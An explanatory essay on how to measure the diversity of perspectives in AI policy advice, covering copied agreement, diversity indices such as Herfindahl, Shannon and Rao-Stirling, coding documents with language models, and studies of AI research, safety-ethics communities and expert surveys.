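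METR's report on Anthropic is a recent example. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to it, most prominently Christiano and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. An official who heard from both that week might have counted two new warnings, but to the extent that both were reacting to METR's report, she had heard roughly one.

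Ten readers still add evidence if they check the study. If they read it separately and each has a 10% chance of spotting a fatal error, the chance that at least one will spot it is about 65%. So a report that has survived careful reading deserves more confidence than one nobody examined. Checking works less well when the evidence is secret, as it partly was here.

The simplest way to find copied agreement is to follow the citations. Todd writes that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but his link leads to an update by the scenario's own authors, so the two articles contain only one assessment. The official could also check whether several people changed their minds within days of the same publication, and ask each what they would think if it had never appeared. Any reasons that don't depend on the publication are separate evidence.

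Shared mistakes are another clue to where shared opinions come from. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, produced a well-known report on AI timelines called *Bio Anchors*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* discusses the report and how one bad estimate can spoil such a forecast. Anyone who adopted the report's dates would also have adopted its errors. One participant suspected that social pressure had influenced such work, but admitted that this was hard to test.

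People can also make the same mistake separately. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered the December 2024 survey, and their median forecast for when AI would solve a major maths problem was almost three decades too late. They may have shared assumptions about what would be difficult for AI, in which case surveying another thousand wouldn't have made the forecast much more accurate.

Agreement is more informative when it comes from people who had been arguing the other side. Kapoor and colleagues reject much of the movement's thinking about policy, but they expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly. Their agreement on this point is better evidence than another endorsement from someone who learned the subject from the same forums and fellowships as the rest of the movement.

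## How to measure the diversity of perspectives

All four explanations hold only if advice on frontier AI comes from a narrow range of perspectives. Checking whether the range is narrow, or whether it is growing, requires measuring it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count, because the arithmetic is fairly easy.

### Decisions to make before counting

A measure could cover everyone who answers a government consultation, only the witnesses at hearings, or the writers whose newsletters congressional aides read. These groups may differ a lot, so an analyst can often get a desired result by choosing which group to measure. The people whose advice officials receive are the relevant group for studying who advises governments, although private briefings leave few records to count.

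The analyst must also decide how much weight to give each person's view. Suppose five commentators hold one view and five hold another, but the first five have 90% of the audience. The split is even if every commentator counts equally, but nine to one if they are weighted by audience size. Weighting them by funding could give a different result again.

Influence on policy might be the best weight, but it is hard to observe. The number of times agencies cite a comment in their final rules may be a poor measure of its influence, because agencies often cite comments they reject. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text didn't change in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment.

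Researchers also have to choose what to classify. Topics are the easiest, but two papers on the same topic can start from opposite premises. Forecasts are easy to compare because they are numbers, but they leave out what people value. Policy proposals matter most to officials, though people often support the same proposal for different reasons. Premises come closest to what "perspective" means here, and researchers can study them systematically. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorted AI experts' beliefs into two clusters: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

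People may still disagree about what makes a group diverse. In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) distinguish three concepts. A group is diverse in the egalitarian sense if its members are spread evenly over the categories, in the representative sense if it resembles some larger population, and in the "normic" sense if few of its members belong to the category people regard as the norm.

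Suppose 70% of people who write about AI policy expect AI to surpass human experts within ten years, 20% doubt it and 10% take no position. A panel of ten that splits seven, two and one is representative. A panel split almost equally among the three positions is more diverse in the egalitarian sense. If the majority position is the norm, a panel of ten doubters is as diverse as possible in the normic sense, even though its members all agree.

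The formulas below all start from the egalitarian concept, so they give a low score to a panel that faithfully represents a one-sided field. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity means something only in a context, so the people concerned should say which differences matter to them. The argument is about the output of language models, but it applies equally well to panels of experts.

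### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) compares how ecologists, economists and others use the word "diversity" and identifies three components. Variety is the number of kinds. Balance is how evenly things are spread among those kinds. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another.

Any one of these can be misleading on its own. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a dozen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but most people would call the second group more diverse. Likewise, a country that gets 90% of its electricity from one of three very different sources may have a less diverse supply than one that relies equally on three similar sources.

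Disparity also affects the other two, because an analyst has to decide how different two views must be to count as separate perspectives. An analyst who groups "AI may escape human control" and "AI may help terrorists" under "catastrophic risk" will count fewer perspectives than one who keeps them separate.

### Formulas for variety and balance

Suppose a field has n funders. Write p₁ for the first funder's share of the money, p₂ for the second's, and so on up to pₙ, so that the shares add up to 1. The Herfindahl index, H, is the sum of the squared shares:

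H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

H is the probability that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder, if the same dollar can be picked twice. It is 1 when a single funder gives all the money and 1/n when n funders give equal amounts. American regulators use the index to judge how concentrated a market is.

Take an invented field whose five funders supply 55%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the money:

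H = 0.3025 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.355

The inverse, 1/H, is about 2.8. This is the effective number of funders, meaning that the field is as concentrated as one with 2.8 equal funders. The same formula works for views. The ten commentators in the example are evenly split between two views, so the effective number of views is 2 if each commentator counts equally, but it falls to 1.2 if they are weighted by readership.

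Shannon entropy, S, comes from information theory and measures how uncertain one would be about the source of a randomly chosen dollar:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. For the five funders, S is about 1.30. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power S gives the effective number, 3.7.

van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, explains why the conversion is useful. If two fields have the same pattern of shares and no funders in common, combining them should double the diversity. The effective number does double, whereas S rises by only 0.69, whatever it was before.

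The two effective numbers, 2.8 and 3.7, differ because squaring the shares gives small funders less weight. Both belong to a family called Hill numbers, in which a setting called q determines how much the small shares matter. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls q a "viewpoint parameter". For the five funders:

| Basis of the effective number | q | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of funders | 0 | 5 |
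| Shannon entropy | 1 | 3.7 |
| Herfindahl index | 2 | 2.8 |
| Largest share only | Infinity | 1.8 |

A researcher just rejected by the main funder will care most about the top row, because there are still four other places to apply. The bottom rows are more useful to someone who worries that the main funder might lose interest. Ecologists once had so many competing measures that one ecologist called species diversity a "nonconcept", according to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025). A growing number now agree on Hill numbers, but users still have to choose q and report its value.

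### Adding disparity

None of these numbers depends on how different the kinds are. The Rao-Stirling index, R, includes this. Write dᵢⱼ for the distance between view i and view j, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they are as different as possible, and pᵢ and pⱼ for the shares of people who hold them:

R = the sum of dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ over all ordered pairs of different views

"Ordered" means the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both count. R is then the average distance between the views of two people picked at random.

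Imagine two communities, each split evenly between two views. Members of the first disagree about whether companies should test their models every six months or every year, a distance of, say, 0.1. Members of the second disagree about whether to ban frontier AI or leave it unregulated, a distance of 1. Both communities have an effective number of 2, but their Rao-Stirling scores are very different:

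First community: R = (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05

Second community: R = (1 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

Stirling counts each pair only once, so his method would give 0.025 and 0.25. Anyone comparing scores from different studies should check which method each used. If every distance is 1, the ordered version of R equals 1 − H. The ordered version also converts to an effective number of views, 1/(1 − R). This is 1.05 for the first community, where people argue about six months or a year, and 2 for the second.

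R also handles duplicates well. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists as one requirement for a good measure that merging two identical kinds shouldn't change the result. Suppose a community is split evenly between views A and B, and an analyst then divides A into two equal groups that differ only in wording. The inverse Herfindahl index rises from 2 to 2.7, but R stays at 0.5 as long as the analyst treats the distance between the two groups as zero.

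The index can also increase when opinion polarises, which is a less obvious fault. Suppose two extreme views are at a distance of 1, with a moderate view halfway between them. If a third of the people hold each view, R is 0.44. If the moderates all leave and half the remaining people hold each extreme view, R rises to 0.5. Stirling wanted his index to be highest when all shares are equal, but it isn't always when the distances differ.

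van Dam points out another problem, which matters for the study of premises. Suppose three reports rest on three premises each. In one set of reports, all three share a single premise. In another, each pair of reports shares a different premise. Any two reports in either set have one premise in common out of the five they use between them, so all the distances are 0.8 and R is the same for both sets. Van Dam's own measure, which looks at the features of the whole set together, gives 2.1 for the first set and 1.9 for the second.

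An official might still prefer the second set, because a false premise there affects at most two reports. All three reports in the first set share a premise, and if it is false, it undermines all of them. A diversity score therefore can't replace a list of who relies on which premise.

Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, argues that variety, balance and disparity can each be measured separately, on a scale from zero to one. Separate measures can show why a combined score, such as Rao-Stirling diversity, has changed. For example, *Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications?* found that a cycle in the Rao-Stirling diversity of patents for one type of solar cell came from changes in variety, and that disparity wasn't needed to explain it.

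### A practicable study of the AI policy debate

A small university team could measure the diversity of premises in American AI policy every year. It might draw a random sample of 100 consultation comments, 100 pieces of written testimony to Congress, 100 think-tank reports and 100 newsletter articles, with no more than one document of each type from any organisation. It would report the four types separately, since they reach officials in different ways.

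Tran and colleagues have already done much of the work of finding the comments. They identified 40 federal consultations on AI, run by ten agencies, which drew 13,698 comments. They sorted the commenters into six types: individuals, civil society, trade associations and coalitions, businesses, universities, and government bodies. After removing near-identical letters from organised campaigns, attachments shorter than two pages and some other material, they were left with 2,664 comments.

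The length rule suited their study of the evidence that commenters cite, but a study of perspectives shouldn't copy it. The rule removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals, and a single paragraph is long enough to state a premise. The team could instead sample short comments separately. It could also count each campaign letter once in the main result and show how the result changes if every signatory is counted.

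Next, two people would independently read each document, with its author's name removed, and mark whether it accepts, rejects or takes no position on each of about 15 premises. The list might include "AI will probably surpass human experts at most tasks within ten years", "companies will not take adequate precautions unless the law requires them" and "present harms deserve more attention than possible catastrophes". At half an hour per document, the year's 400 documents would take each person 200 hours, or 400 hours in total.

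Some agreement between coders is luck. Cohen's kappa, κ, allows for this:

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Here a is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.7. In Tran and colleagues' study, four of the researchers marked where the citations were in a few comments and reached a κ of 0.71. Premises are vaguer than citations, so a first attempt at coding them would probably score lower. The team would then rewrite the unclear definitions, test them on new documents, and leave any premise that still failed out of the main score.

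The distance between two organisations could be the share of premises on which they take opposite sides, among those that both address. Each organisation then counts as its own "view" in the Rao-Stirling formula, so nobody has to sort organisations into camps. The team would publish one score with all organisations weighted equally, one weighted by audience and one by income.

Comparing years needs some care, because larger samples usually contain more kinds of things. *More Is Not More* (2026) therefore draws random subsamples of equal size. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, argue that equal size isn't enough, since the same number of texts captures less of a more varied debate. They estimate each sample's coverage, or how much of the full range it captures, and cut the samples down to equal coverage. If 50 of the 500 policy proposals in a sample appear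 only once, coverage is about 90%, so roughly one in ten further proposals would be new.

The team should also randomly split one year's documents in half many times and measure how much the halves differ, much as the Music Lab researchers did with their independent listeners. A change between years that is no bigger than the differences between halves could easily be chance.

Finally, it should publish the list of documents, both coders' marks, the weights and the distances, so that critics can recalculate the scores with their own choices. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) used three diversity measures, with three settings each, to check that its findings about research topics didn't depend on one formula.

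### Language models as coders

A language model could read thousands of documents at little cost, but the choice of model can change the result. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on a rule about shops that accept federal food benefits. All four could tell whether a comment supported the rule, with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. They differed much more when asked to name each comment's main argument.

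Najera and colleagues measured the spread of these arguments by Shannon entropy in bits. The average ranged from 5.2 bits with one model to 6.0 with another, equivalent to about 36 and 64 equally common themes. A team that switched from the first model to the second between one year and the next could have reported a rise of almost 80% in diversity even if no comment had changed.

Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories, written by human experts, brought their entropy scores close together, at 2.2 to 2.5 bits. But the models matched the human coding of themes only 41% to 70% of the time. Similar diversity scores can therefore come from quite different readings of the same documents.

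In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how such errors affect research findings. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and checked 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models, and identifying premises is more like classifying ideology and framing. Better models carried less risk, though high accuracy didn't remove it, and today's models are better than the ones tested.

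They also found that a dishonest researcher could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, just by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. The team should therefore publish its choice of model and prompt before it sees any results.

To validate a model, the two human coders would first code a random sample of documents that nobody had used to develop the prompt. The team would then compare the model's codes with theirs for each premise and each type of author. Comparing by author type matters because a model may code some authors' documents more accurately than others'. *DOCKET* (2026) found that when models wrote comments on proposed rules, the comments agreed most with government and industry. Although this finding is about writing rather than coding, it is a good reason to check whether a model miscodes documents from civil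 rights groups more often than those from companies.

When the model changes, the team should recode the previous year's documents with the new one. It should also calculate the diversity score from the human-coded sample alone. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for errors. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but caused researchers to miss more real effects. For 400 documents a year, having people do all the coding is probably simplest.

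### Four hard cases

The table shows four invented debates, each with ten organisations of equal size. Any two opposing views are a distance of 1 apart. The first three columns of figures are effective numbers calculated from the Herfindahl index.

| Case | Organisations | Funders | Published views | Rao-Stirling score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine agree, and a company pays the tenth to argue the opposite | 10 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
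| One donor funds all ten, which split evenly between two views | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All ten publish the same view, but four privately reject it | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| All ten agree because the evidence is strong | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

When a company pays an organisation to argue a contrarian view, both measures of views rise as if someone had looked at the evidence and reached a different conclusion. Weighting by money makes this worse, because a larger payment increases the organisation's share. The argument may still be good, and officials may benefit from hearing it, but they can't infer from it how many people find it convincing. A useful check is whether the organisation held the same view before the company paid it.

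Suppose one donor funds ten organisations that disagree with one another. Counting the organisations would overstate the field's independence, because one decision by the donor could close all ten. Using the number of funders to measure diversity of opinion would hide the organisations' disagreements. Even a count of funders can overstate independence when several donors follow the same adviser, as some do in AI safety.

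Every measure based on published work gives misleading results when dissenters stay silent. If the four dissenters spoke up, the effective number of views would rise from 1 to 1.9 and the Rao-Stirling score from 0 to 0.48. Until they do, their debate gets the same scores as the true consensus. The scores are correct for the true consensus, but anyone who takes a low score as a sign of trouble will misjudge it. Recruiting a few dissenters there would raise the scores and might make the advice worse.

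An anonymous survey could help tell these two cases apart, though in a small field people may fear being identified. A list experiment gives them more protection. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I disagree with my organisation's public position on AI risk". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of respondents privately disagree. The method needs several hundred people to give a reasonably precise answer, so it could work for AI policy as a whole but not for a single think tank.

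## What the measurements have found

Researchers who measure diversity in this field have mostly studied scientific papers, which are easy to collect in bulk and come with authors, dates and abstracts. Papers are only indirect evidence about the advice governments receive, although some of the same people and organisations produce both.

### Topics in AI research

For the first version of their study, posted in 2020, Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million papers that had appeared by August of that year on arXiv, a site where scientists share papers before peer review. To find the ones on AI, they took the papers in four arXiv categories and added others that used the same vocabulary unusually often.

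Klinger and colleagues then ran a topic model, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. It produced 750 groups. One contained "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", and another "revenue", "ads" and "click". They dropped 193 groups, mostly strings of stock academic phrases, and treated the rest as the topics of AI research.

Their three measures were balance, the Rao-Stirling index, and one named after the economist Martin Weitzman. The Weitzman measure adds up the differences between topics and ignores how many papers each topic has. A field could score well on it even if nearly every paper were about the same thing, as long as a few rare topics were very different from the rest.

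Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose sharply after 2012, when researchers were applying deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) to one problem after another. Both stopped rising in about 2017. Most of the rise in the Weitzman measure came earlier, and it then levelled off. By 2020 diversity had stalled and had perhaps begun to fall, so "narrowing" is a strong word for what had happened up to then.

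Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to all the others. For each version of each measure, they drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of the measures. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and computer hardware, while academics did more work on medicine, law and ethics.

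The result was weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues examined 188 of them from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each published. Companies were less diverse in 15 of 18 estimates, but only five estimates were statistically significant by the usual standard. Some universities were also among the least diverse organisations. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford scored about as low as Google and Microsoft, though these estimates were imprecise.

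The same universities often publish with companies, and 60% of the company papers had a co-author from an academic institution. The study can't show whether the companies narrowed these universities' research or chose partners who already shared their interests. Company papers received about twice as many citations as other papers, after adjustment for topic and year.

### Newer evidence on narrowing

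*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. The researchers measured how much the vocabulary of two papers overlapped, averaged over many pairs. The average overlap hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it rose almost in a straight line, starting long before ChatGPT appeared. Bekkerman and colleagues think this is because computer scientists converged on deep learning and generative AI.

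This doesn't prove that AI research itself became narrower. If AI papers make up a growing share of computer science, two randomly chosen computer science papers will tend to look more alike, even if AI research is as varied as ever.

Diversity also seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, but Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of the fall came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. Once they removed 105 stock phrases, the trend looked more like the flat ones in physics and mathematics. Policy documents are also full of standard wording, so a study that uses this method on them would need the same check.

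Two studies of AI papers seem to disagree. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked topics at five AI venues from 2017 to 2025. At one venue for language research, the number of papers on large language models rose sharply after 2022, to about 445 in 2025, while machine translation, once the leading topic, stopped growing. *Paper Espresso* (2026) describes a system that labelled 13,388 papers. Their topic diversity stayed roughly flat, with an average Shannon entropy of 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics.

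Both findings can be right, because the studies sorted papers differently. The stable figure in *Paper Espresso* comes from 6,673 very specific labels. *Paper Espresso* also merged these labels into broader topics, and five of those topics covered more than 56% of the papers. If researchers leave machine translation for 20 different problems in language models, the specific labels will show variety while the broad ones show researchers crowding into one area. The broad labels are more useful to someone who worries that the field depends on one technology.

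*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which divides AI research into 150 topics, also suggests that deep learning may have overshadowed other subjects. The newer work doesn't repeat the comparison between companies and universities, so the finding from that comparison still rests on papers from 2020 and earlier.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller examined whether AI safety and AI ethics have little to do with each other, which is a separate question from whether the field lacks variety.

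The study collected 102,329 papers published since 2020 at 12 conferences, nine on machine learning or language technology and three on ethics or security. It kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that weren't mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

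A paper with only safety keywords counted as "pure safety", one with only ethics keywords as "pure ethics", and one with both as "mixed". About 45% of papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and just under 10% mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together.

Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself, measured here as the share of links that join two people from the same community. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

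The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the communities lowers both groups' scores but counts only once in the total. The percentages imply that for every 100 links between the communities there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

Safety: 277/(277 + 100) = 73.5%

Ethics: 214/(214 + 100) = 68.2%

Overall: (277 + 214)/(277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

These sums include no third group, yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed and publish on both subjects. Two people who wrote a paper together can't be pure members of opposite communities, because the keywords in that paper count towards both their labels. To calculate the 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to one community or the other, though they don't explain how.

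The shared keywords also make co-authors more likely to get the same label. If two researchers have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half the evidence for each person's label is the same paper, so their labels are likely to match even if they chose each other at random. Roytburg and Miller reduced this effect by excluding authors with only one paper, but that removed 78% of the authors, including most newcomers. They also checked their results by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't solve the problem because it breaks the connection between people's labels and their joint papers. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

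### The people who connect the two communities

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. A few well-connected people appeared in most of these chains, from which they concluded that contact between the communities is fragile. Their comparison with the shuffled labels makes this less striking:

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
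| --- | --- | --- |
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows show that a few people would connect almost any two groups in this network. Most co-author networks have such people, often the heads of large laboratories. The third row is better evidence of a divide, since safety and ethics researchers are further apart than expected by chance.

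The ethics community is not very close-knit either. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

The keywords are a weakness throughout. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a paper on how to regulate catastrophic risks could count as ethics. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a study of biased hiring software could be labeled mixed if it mentioned either. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also accepted 41% and 56%, respectively, of the papers they should have rejected. Screening with the language model removed most of these errors, but it only determined which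 papers were kept, and the labels still came from the keywords.

Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of contact, because people can read, review and debate one another's work for years without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller chose it over citations because a citation may mean very little, and they accept that their results show social separation more than a lack of shared ideas.

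Even with these faults, the study makes it hard to describe research on AI's risks as uniform. The field looks more like two overlapping communities, one of them loosely connected. An official who consults only one community could hear many similar opinions and wrongly conclude that experts agree.

### The arguments behind the split

Many ethics researchers argue that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This argument is convincing only if the two causes draw on the same resources. They often have different donors, so a foundation that stopped funding work on extinction wouldn't necessarily spend the money on discrimination. Legislators' time is a better example of a shared resource, since a committee with few staff can prepare only a few bills.

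Some safety researchers reply that the ethics community's recommendations are too vague to use, because an engineer can't tell from a demand for "justice" which part of a model to change. Ethics researchers can answer that the best remedy may not involve changing the model. If software wrongly cuts off people's benefits, for example, a welfare office could stop using it or give claimants a right of appeal.

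The communities also mean different things by "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet one document's standard of safety and fail the other's. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether deepfake photographs weren't "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them.

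Wang sees this as the question "safety for whom?" The question applies even to extinction, which would kill everyone, because the measures that might prevent it would burden some people more than others. Wang also thinks the vagueness of the word "safety" is useful, because it lets groups with different aims work on the same policy. A White House executive order could cover civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under the heading of safety.

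### Connecting the two through shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the AI ethics and AI safety communities work on problems they already share, without first agreeing on values. They distinguish this from attacking the other side, ignoring it, or sharing a conference without addressing each other's arguments. To find shared problems, they gathered 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and one of them assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies from a list covering both fields. They then looked for papers from one field that fit the other field's categories.

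Ethics and safety researchers shared concerns about unreliable benchmarks, models whose decisions nobody can explain, deliberate misuse and weak governance. They often want the same thing for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers want explanations so that people can challenge a model's decisions, while safety researchers want them so that engineers can prevent failures. Roytburg and Miller suggest a joint benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

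Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the wording of the two fields' abstracts has grown more similar, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. This is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's results, since people can take up the same subjects without meeting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that some of the increase in similarity may come from researchers in both fields now using AI to help them write. Their safety collection includes work from general AI laboratories such as Google Research and Meta, so it covers more than the AI safety community. Only one person assigned the categories, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

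Ethics and safety researchers still use different methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor AI models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't find in ethics research. Joint projects could spread both methods, but they could also make the field less diverse if researchers gave up awkward questions in order to cooperate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that compromise may sometimes weaken governance, so they recommend structured debates in which each side sets out where it still disagrees.

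### What AI researchers believe

Surveys can reveal opinions that people don't publish, but the answers depend heavily on the question. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered one version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

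A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not their main concern. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, so the two surveys are consistent. But a newspaper could report that scientists fear the end of humanity, or that they don't, depending on which survey it cited.

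Researchers also differ by employer. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any public data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics' views were closer to the public's. The survey team thought "a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of opinion among researchers.

Opinion may have shifted as AI has advanced. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. How well the survey represents the whole field depends on who replied.

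Low response rates can distort such figures substantially. If 30% of researchers want a slowdown and they are twice as likely as the others to answer, they will make up 46% of the replies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the study that sorted experts' beliefs into two clusters, received about 110 responses to 1,090 invitations, a rate of 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The clusters are a useful hypothesis about how experts' premises fit together, but the sample is too small and unusual to show how common each cluster is.

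The audience at an event can be even more unusual. Before a discussion of AI risk at Harvard, attendees' average estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 50.5%, about three times the average in the 2023 survey. The organisers think the main reasons for the difference include who chose to attend and how much AI had improved since the survey.

### Countries, employers and disciplines

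Some of the most recent figures on where experts come from are in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 people who work on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. Almost all the participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe:

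| Region | Experts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 91 | 43% |
| Europe | 76 | 36% |
| Asia | 17 | 8% |
| Oceania | 15 | 7% |
| Middle East | 6 | 3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1% |
| Africa | 2 | 1% |
| Other | 1 | Under 1% |

Asia's share is small given how much AI research China produces. But the researchers chose whom to invite, so the table may reflect their contacts as much as the field. Of the experts who named an employer, 4% worked for a frontier company and 45% worked at universities. About a quarter of all the experts were women.

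In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that such imbalances affect which problems researchers notice. For example, Western work on fairness tends to concentrate on race and gender, whereas in India caste, religion and the country's 22 official languages also matter. Background could plausibly influence perspective in this way. They also cite a study that found that 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. The study is more direct evidence of what researchers value, though it is now old.

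There is less information about disciplines. Participants in the Delphi study reported which risks they knew about, and 57% claimed expertise in failures of governance, but a lawyer, an economist or an engineer could each have given that answer. The conferences Roytburg and Miller studied are mostly for computer scientists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may have missed work on AI in law, philosophy and other fields. Neither study can therefore show how much those fields contribute to the debate.

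### Policy commentary

None of these studies measures the range of perspectives in policy commentary, such as think-tank reports, newsletters, podcasts and briefings for officials. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, including much of what people write on LessWrong, because such posts usually lack the standard information that databases record about papers. The study of the 2025 White House consultation covered one kind of policy document, but only from that consultation, so it can't show whether the range of views is growing or shrinking.

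The findings about papers don't show whether commentary is narrower or broader than research. It could be narrower if a few writers have most of the readers, or broader because nobody needs a laboratory or a referee's approval to write a newsletter.

In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, a group closer to the people who advise governments. They disagreed about most things, but more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with the technology. The survey didn't record which of them publish their views or whether any official reads what they publish.

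## Does a wider range of views lead to better judgement?

The foreign policy experts in the CFR survey disagreed about most things. Disagreement can help an official even when most of the experts are wrong. When their advice is numerical, simple algebra gives the size of the benefit.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose three advisers estimate how many months a testing rule would delay a company's next model. They say 6, 8 and 13, and the true figure is 10.

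| Adviser | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| Average | 9 | 9.67 | 8.67 |

The average estimate misses by only 1, although no single adviser came closer than 2. The bottom row explains why:

Group's squared error = average squared error − spread

1 = 9.67 − 8.67

This holds for any set of estimates. Write x for one estimate, m for the average estimate and t for the truth. Then:

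(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The middle term averages to zero across the advisers because the distances above and below m cancel out. That leaves the average squared error on the left, and the spread plus the group's squared error on the right.

The spread can't be negative, so by this measure the average estimate is never worse than the typical adviser's. But the equation doesn't mean that variety is good in itself. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that ability and diversity play unequal parts in it. If every adviser is exactly right, the group is too, but no amount of spread guarantees a good answer.

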